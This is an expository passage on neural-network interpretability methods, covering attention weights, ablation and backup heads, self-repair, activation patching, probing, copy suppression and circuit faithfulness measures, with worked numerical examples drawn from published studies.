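Results on a task that does not need attention are still evidence about the networks trained on that task. If shuffling the attention weights of a trained news classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, its heatmaps do not explain those predictions, even if the task is a poor test of attention in general. People who look at heatmaps from a news classifier need to know this. Leaving such datasets out makes attention look more reliable than it will be for users who have not checked whether their own task needs it.

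A large gap between the two networks is more informative than a small one. Suppose no network with equal weights can exceed an F1 of 0.706 on Diabetes. Then a network that reaches 0.775 must rely on its attention for at least some summaries. Otherwise, we could make its weights equal without changing its predictions, and it would still score 0.775. This is a strong assumption, because Wiegreffe and Pinter report only one score for the baseline, and more training might have improved it. We also can't tell from the F1 on the whole test set which predictions depend on attention.

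We also can't tell from the size of the accuracy gap whether the attention weights are arbitrary. Learned attention helped most on Diabetes and hardly at all on SST, yet of the two, SST was the one where the weights stayed stable across random seeds. Something in the SST reviews leads different networks to attend to the same words, even though doing so hardly improves accuracy.

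## What removing a component shows

Training a new network without a component shows whether the task requires it. To find out whether an existing network relies on a component, researchers usually ablate it and check whether the output changes. The component may explain something even if the output stays the same, and a change in the output does not prove that the component explains it.

### Two causes that are each enough

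Suppose two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired. If something is a cause only when the outcome would not have happened without it, then neither shot caused his death, which is absurd.

The but-for test, which is common in law, fails here. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. According to *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for being a cause, because a cause can fail it when the event is overdetermined or a backup was available.

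Theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of one particular event, are attempts to repair the test. The best known is by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In their stock example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, either of which alone would have burned the forest down. To test whether the lightning was a cause, we imagine that the arsonist dropped no match and hold that fixed. The fire then depends on the lightning. As *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, this makes the lightning a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the match.

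Halpern later proposed a stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The arsonist did drop the match, so the forest burns with or without the lightning. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) concludes that neither factor is a cause by itself, but the two together are. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's measure of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the sum of the number of factors in the cause and the number of other facts held fixed. Each factor here gets 1/2.

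Under both definitions, the lightning has a role that it lacks under the but-for test. The definitions also suggest ablating components in combination, not only one at a time.

However, a cause is not always an explanation. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* describes two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If either match is enough to start the fire, each arsonist alone explains it, even though removing one would not prevent it. If both matches are needed, removing either arsonist would prevent the fire, but neither arsonist alone explains it, under reasonable assumptions about what the person asking already knows.

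A backup is a different case. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe a house that fire A burns down shortly before fire B would have. Fire A is the actual cause, even though the house would have burned down without it. They imagine firefighters reaching the house after A would arrive but before B would, so that the house burns only if A comes. We get the same answer by holding fixed the fact that fire B did not burn the house. In a network, this means holding possible backup components at the values they had in the ordinary run.

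### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right one of two names in the task that Chen and colleagues and Mahale later used. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect which name appears twice, others steer later heads away from it, and three Name Mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

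They measured performance with logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, this difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them Backup Name Mover heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like Name Movers, while two attended equally to both names.

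The Name Movers are like fire A because they do write the name in the ordinary run, though someone who looked only at the 5% would conclude that they hardly matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output only along its direct path to the logits, which left the other heads' outputs unchanged, the logit difference dropped sharply. They also simulated what each Name Mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

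Removing the model's MLP blocks gave a similar result. The model still performed well when any single block after the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all of them were removed.

Wang and colleagues designed a test for missing backups. If C is the circuit, M the whole model, and F the average logit difference, then for every set K of components in the circuit, this gap should be small:

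|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model M contains two identical circuits joined by an OR, and a researcher finds only one of them, C. C reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But if K, the set of components removed from both C and M, is all of C, then nothing remains of C while M still works, so the gap between their scores is large. For the name circuit, the gaps were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. In a search for the worst case, the gap reached 3.09, not far below the model's full score of 3.56. So even this circuit, which includes the known backups, leaves out something the model can use.

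### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. So dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance:

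- The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when we replace the layer's output and let all later layers react.
- The direct effect is the change when we replace the layer's output and hold everything else at its ordinary value.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also damage the later layers that depend on it. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and some MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less.

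In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text across several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

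Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

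change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

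They also doubt that the Backup Name Movers are dedicated backups, because these heads move names in other texts without any ablation. On one hypothesis, many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it signals to the others that it is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this but note that heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have such replacements.

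It can seem unclear what the "true effect" of a head is if the rest of the model fully compensates for its loss, but we can resolve this by separating two effects. The direct effect is what the head itself added to the logit in this run, and the total effect is what would change if the head were removed. Neither is enough by itself. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because these layers act through later ones.

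Since self-repair is usually partial, removing components one at a time still finds many of the important ones. But it can miss some completely, such as the three core connections in Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-2, which mattered only when two of them were missing.

### Neurons that matter but hardly vary

If we cut the power to a calculator that shows 12, the display goes blank. The power supply is necessary for the output, but it does not explain why the calculator shows 12 rather than 15. Similarly, a component of a network can be necessary for an output without explaining why the network produces that output rather than another.

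*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A language model with 32 billion parameters answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The comparison shows that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but not what they contribute to it.

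In his first study, Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. He measured the margin, the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one, and selected 12 neurons with a large effect on it. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to their combined effect. The chosen neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

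When Yavuz instead replaced the neurons' values with the values they had on other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contains anything about a particular capital, so the effect of zeroing is weaker evidence than it looks that the neurons help the model to recall capitals.

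The neuron is more likely to support some later step that every question needs than to push the model towards one letter, though Yavuz did not trace how. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options. A constant push towards A would help when A is right and hurt when B is right.

These neurons help explain why the model can answer such questions at all, but not why it chose Paris over Stockholm. Their values would have been almost the same if the right answer had been Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this. Yavuz recommends also comparing with values from other inputs of the same type.

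### Separate groups that change the same answer

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and patched in the values they had when the prompt was only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

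Yavuz tested all 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on every question. The last column of the table covers only the questions where all 12 neurons together flipped the answer, and shows how often two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it.

| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Two separate subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
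| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Removing random neurons never flipped an answer. Removing the chosen neurons had much less effect on other two-step questions, so these neurons are more specific than those in the first study.

Still, flipping the answer does not show that the neurons stand for Simba. When Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin fell by 85% to 92% of its original size, depending on the model. With the matching first step, it fell by 152% to 189%. These are medians with wide ranges, but they suggest that about half the effect comes from disturbing the original answer rather than from inserting the new one.

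Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one model, and the questions differ in other ways too.

Effects that simply add up would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five of them flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. The neurons work in the same way in both cases. Yavuz found that the effects of his neurons roughly added up, though a subset's combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Two separate subsets may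 therefore be parts of one large sum rather than rival mechanisms.

The study is a small, single-author preprint. Its models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the results for subsets apply only to the 12 neurons selected for each question. Yavuz changed values only at the last token, compared each selected group with only one random group, and identified the separate subsets by their margins without checking what text the model would generate. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

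### Patches through a dormant direction

A patch can also change the output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h_1 + 2 × h_2 + 1 × h_3

Only h_3 carries the input to the output. The unit h_1 contains x but is disconnected from the output. The unit h_2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

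Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole component. One such direction gives h_1 and h_2 equal weight. For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), so h_1 + h_2 is 1. For an input of 5, the sum is 5. To patch from the second run into the first, we raise the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to both h_1 and h_2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h_3. The information came from the disconnected unit, and the patch moved it into the dormant unit, which is always 0 in an ordinary run.

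Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model predict the wrong name. They used an optimizer to find one direction inside an MLP block and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much the logit difference between the names fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

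| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the optimizer | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The optimizer could find a direction with a stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's parameters with random numbers.

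In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test would also class h_3 as an illusion, even though h_3 is the unit that carries the input. Part of the h_3 direction has no effect on the output, because lowering h_2 by 1 cancels the effect of raising h_3 by 2. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

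This figure depends on the patching method. Makelov and colleagues rescale what is left of the direction to length one before they use it. Wu and colleagues mention this and expect it to make matters worse, but with rescaling the output is 5 again, so h_3 passes. The direction that combines h_1 and h_2 then passes too, so Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part does not separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

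Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share such a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the choice by itself. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, which tried to change the facts a model gives, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction in that experiment to a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for any other fact.

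The −8% is the best evidence about the MLP block. The block's activations differed between the two sentences, but swapping all of them did not move the model towards the wrong name. Two parts of the block might still carry the name order and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues admit this but find it implausible, because they expect to find such directions in every MLP block between two communicating components. Intervening on the MLP direction can influence GPT-2, as Wu and colleagues insist, but there is little reason to think that the direction explains what GPT-2 does when nobody intervenes.

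### What each replacement value tests

The effect of removing a neuron can depend on the value that replaces it, as an invented network shows. Neuron X is 3 for every film review. Neuron Y is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and half of the reviews are positive. The network computes X + 2Y − 3 and calls a review positive if the result is above 0. For a positive review, the score is 2. The table shows the score after we replace one neuron's value.

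| Replacement value | Score with X replaced | Score with Y replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 0 |
| Average over all reviews | 2 | 0 |
| Value from a random review | 2 | 2 or −2 |
| Value from a negative review | 2 | −2 |

Zeroing tests whether the network relies on any part of a component's output, including a constant part. In this example it makes X look more important than Y, although only Y distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones. Zeroing can also push the network far from its ordinary states. Rushing and Nanda advise against it. They found that zeroing could change the scale of the residual stream so much that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

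Averaging over a set of texts keeps what is constant across them and removes what varies, so the choice of texts matters. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

Resampling replaces a component's value with its value on another input, usually a random one. This tests whether the output depends on the component's value for the original input. A single draw can mislead, because the component may have the same value on both inputs, as Y does for half of the reviews. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and still found large differences between them.

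Patching replaces a component's value with the one it has on another input, which the researcher chooses for a particular contrast, such as a negative review or the first step of a riddle. It tests whether this change moves the output towards the corresponding answer. Patching a whole component gives it a value that it has on a real input, but patching a single direction may create a combination of values that no input produces.

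With any of these replacements, later components can still react and hide the effect of the removal. To tell an idle component from one with a backup, a researcher also has to hold the later components at their ordinary values or remove the suspected backups.

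## Components that carry unused information or lower accuracy

Ablation and patching test whether a network's output depends on a component. Many researchers have instead tested what information a component contains, assuming that a network uses the information it has, but this assumption is often false. A network may also depend on a component that makes its answers worse.

### Reading information off a network

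A probe, or probing classifier, is a small model that predicts some property from a network's internal vectors. For example, a researcher might run a trained network on sentences, collect the vector for each word, and train the probe to predict the word's part of speech from that vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain enough information to predict a word's part of speech.

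A probe's high score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

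A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large gap between the two scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language, because it gives "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. It therefore regards the best solution to that task as pure memorization.

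Even a well-chosen probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

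One recurrent network had a probing accuracy of 82.8% after training only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the information the probe detected came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the embeddings started from random values, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

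In a simpler experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the network only had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity to store it.

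### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with ablation. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used from BERT's final vectors. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the edited vectors. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

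The table shows four of the six properties studied. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its ordinary accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
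| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing them slightly improved BERT's accuracy. Gains and losses could cancel out in the accuracy score, so Elazar and colleagues also measured how much the removal changed BERT's probabilities for all words. The average divergence was 0.01, the same as after removing random directions. BERT therefore seems to make almost no use of phrase boundaries in the final step of word prediction.

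This result applies to one place in the network and one way of running it. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. Phrase boundaries also had more influence in BERT's middle layers, so information that is not used at the last step may have been useful earlier.

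The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove properties correlated with the intended one. It also becomes uninformative when it removes too much. In the test on grammatical relations between words, with the target word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the method removed the probe's directions or random ones. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses those relations.

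These networks are all far older than current language models, but language models can also contain information they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This result does not by itself show why the model failed to give the right answer.

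One possible reason is that the model's output depends on a different direction in its vectors from the one the probe uses. If a final vector is (h_1, h_2) and the output depends only on h_1, a probe can recover an answer from h_2 that the model never gives. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, the model's vectors distinguished singular from plural subjects before its output layer did. In a smaller Pythia model, replacing an early output layer with the final one raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%, though this gain depended on the coordinate frame of the final layer.

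*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides clearer evidence from interventions on small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The depth of nesting, distances within the nested structure, and the most recent bracket still open could all be read from the models' internal vectors. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse. Of the three, only the most recent open bracket explains how these models did the task.

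A component may also contain information that seems to explain a mistake without causing it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a language model with 160 million parameters at a stage of training when it chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing. One direction in its vectors encoded whether a name had already appeared. Subtracting four times this direction lowered accuracy further, to 23.0%, though it should have raised accuracy if the direction had caused the wrong choices.

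### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They found attention heads, the Negative Name Mover heads, that attend to the correct name and lower its logit, while the Name Mover heads raise it. They speculated that the negative heads make the model less confident, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, number 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

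The head's parameters support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In a simplified test of what the head attends to, the token the model was predicting attracted the most attention for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' scores. They then compared the damage with the damage from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

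effect explained = 1 − D_partial / D_full

Here D_partial and D_full are the average KL divergences between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions after each ablation. The result was 76.9%, the highest for any head McDougall and colleagues tested. But ablations of this kind also preserved more than half of many other heads' effect, so the figure does not mean that copy suppression is 76.9% specific to this head. In a stricter test, the head's attention could depend only on which words the model was predicting. This preserved just 25% of the effect, or 61% after the researchers included related words and fitted extra parameters for each token.

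A head that hurts performance on the name task can help on ordinary text because repeating an earlier word is sometimes wrong. The usual training loss for a correct word with probability p is −ln p, which becomes very large when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose a model must choose between two words, one of which appeared earlier, and copying that word is right nine times out of ten. The table shows the model's average loss with and without suppression.

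| | Probability of the copied word | Loss when copying is right | Loss when copying is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suppression | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| With suppression | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

Suppressing copying makes the right word less likely in nine cases out of ten but still lowers the average loss. In the name task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so suppression only does harm. The heads reduce GPT-2's margin between the right and wrong names but leave its accuracy mostly intact.

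On web text, this head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, but it lowered the average loss. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to know why the head formed during training, because the reason may differ from what it does in the finished model. Copy suppression also accounts for 39% of the self-repair that occurs when the Name Movers are removed, because the negative heads then have less copying to suppress.

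A similar mechanism appears in newer models with three to four billion parameters. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave these models sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and asked for the label of a new sentence. About two dozen heads, which they call brakes, lowered the score of the label that had appeared most recently. Removing the brakes almost tripled the average margin in favour of the right label, but also biased the model towards the most recent one. Someone who kept only helpful components would leave out the brakes and could not explain why the full model lacks this bias.

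### A cue that explains mistakes

Datasets can contain cues that predict the right answer without being part of the task. In one version of their experiment with strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into both strings whenever the first letters matched. A network trained on this data could ignore the first letters and answer "same" whenever it found a c.

Suppose a network has learned this rule and then sees "acb" and "bca". It answers "same" because both contain a c, although the first letters differ. The shared c explains the mistake because the network still relies on it when it no longer indicates the right answer. If an explanation had to cite something that helps accuracy, we would have to reject the correct explanation of this error.

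An importance measure based on accuracy could miss the cue. Suppose half of the new pairs contain c, regardless of their first letters. The network is then right 50% of the time. Shuffling the cue among the pairs leaves accuracy at 50%, so the cue appears unimportant. But half of the network's answers change, because the network relies entirely on whether c is present. If c instead appeared only in pairs with different first letters, the network would always be wrong, and shuffling the cue would improve its accuracy.

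### Explaining the output and explaining the loss

These cases involve two different things that we might want to explain: what the network outputs, and how good that output is. We can write the difference using the value functions from game theory. Let f_S(x) be the network's output on input x when only the parts in S are present, let y be the correct answer, and let ℓ be the loss. Then

output: v(S) = f_S(x)

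loss: v(S) = −ℓ(f_S(x), y)

The minus sign means that a part gets positive credit if it reduces the loss. Only the second value function contains the correct answer.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes. Part A adds 3 to the first class's score and part B subtracts 1, so the score is 2. The second class's score is 0. If the first class is correct, the network gives it a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Without B, the score would be 3 and the loss would fall to 0.05. B therefore makes this prediction worse, but an explanation that mentions only A gives a score of 3 instead of the network's actual score of 2.

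The Shapley values of the two parts are:

| What we explain | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| The score of the first class | 3 | −1 |
| The loss, if the first class is correct | 0.92 | −0.35 |
| The loss, if the second class is correct | −2.08 | 0.65 |

When the correct answer changes, the credit for the loss changes sign, even though the network's calculation stays the same. Correcting a label in the dataset should not change the explanation of how the network reached its score. A complete explanation of the score should therefore include B, whether B helps or harms.

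Attributing the loss is still the right choice for some purposes, such as finding which inputs help make a model accurate. SAGE, a method from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), does this by applying Shapley values to a model's predictive power over a whole dataset. Each input's score is the average of its loss attributions for individual examples, so a score near zero can mean either that the input does nothing or that its benefits and harms cancel out.

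McDougall and colleagues' explanation of the copy-suppression head covers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, where benefits and harms cancel out, but only 45% when they count the size of every change in the loss, good or bad. They attribute the lower figure to the many cases where the head is not very useful. Their explanation therefore seems better at describing how the head helps the model than at describing everything it does.

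### Circuits that do better than the whole model

The same choice arises when researchers evaluate a circuit, since they can ask whether it gets the right answers or whether it behaves like the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, observe that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both. They start from a single ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

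Here m is the average logit difference in favour of the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit has the same average logit difference as the whole network.

In the two-part example, the whole network has a score of 2 and the empty circuit has a score of 0. The circuit {A, B} has a ratio of 1, and the circuit {A} has a ratio of 1.5. Mueller and colleagues define two measures, which add up results over circuits of different sizes:

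CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the network's connections. {A} scores better than {A, B} on CPR, where a higher ratio is better, but worse on CMD, where a ratio closer to 1 is better. Mueller and colleagues consider both measures valid. They recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

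If the aim is to explain the model, the second standard is the right one, and the extra performance of {A} is an error because the explanation has left out something that holds the model back. Similarly, a circuit for the labelling task that omits the brakes would have a larger margin than the full model but would wrongly predict a bias towards the most recent label. Such a circuit can still show which parts are enough to do the task, and it may help engineers improve the model.

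*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding harmful components. Suppose three parts contribute 2, 2 and −3, for a total score of 1. A method that ranks parts by the size of their effect picks −3 first, which gives a ratio of −3. A method that ranks only helpful parts picks a 2 first, which gives a ratio of 2, closer to the target of 1. The first method therefore gets a worse result at this size, even though it found the most influential part. This is a good objection to adding up scores over very small circuits, but not to matching the model, since all three parts together give a ratio of exactly 1.

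A ratio of 1 is also not enough by itself. If the network in the three-part example also had a fourth part that contributed 1 and a fifth that contributed −1, the fourth alone would match the total score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) therefore warns that agreement on a single input reveals little about whether the circuit and the model use similar algorithms. Matching an average can also mislead, because a circuit can be too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others. A better test compares the circuit and the model on each of many inputs, including some that the model gets wrong. On the new strings with a random c, a circuit that detects the letter c would match the network's answer every time but be right only half the time. A circuit that compared the first letters would always be right, but it would match the network only half the time and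 explain none of its mistakes.

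## What attention weights and other internal measures track

We can test a circuit by running it and comparing its output with the full model's. An attention weight is only a number inside the calculation, so researchers have mostly tested it against other measures of importance.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

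τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. The table shows the average τ between attention and the other measures, as a range where the two classes differ. The averaging network processes each word independently of its neighbours.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, averaging network |
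|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

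Jain and Wallace expected a faithful explanation to agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores. But they concede that neither is ground truth and that the required strength of agreement is subjective. A low correlation is therefore evidence against attention as an explanation only if all three measures are supposed to track the same thing.

In a recurrent network, attention weights measure something different from gradients and leave-one-out scores. An attention weight applies to the hidden state at one position, while leave-one-out scores and gradients, which Jain and Wallace computed with the attention weights held fixed, also include a word's effect on the hidden states at other positions. Suppose the largest attention weight is on "time", but the hidden state there mostly contains information about "waste". Attention would rank "time" first and gradients would rank "waste" first, and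 both rankings would be correct.

In the averaging network, a word's vector enters the average only at its own position. With attention held fixed, the word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word, so the rankings of words by gradient and by attention are bound to be similar. The higher correlations show that each attention weight in such a network applies to a single word, but they do not provide independent evidence that attention is a good measure.

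Jain and Wallace also found that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agree with each other more than either agrees with attention. We should expect this, since both measure the effect of changing an input word. Attention may still be a sound measure of something else.

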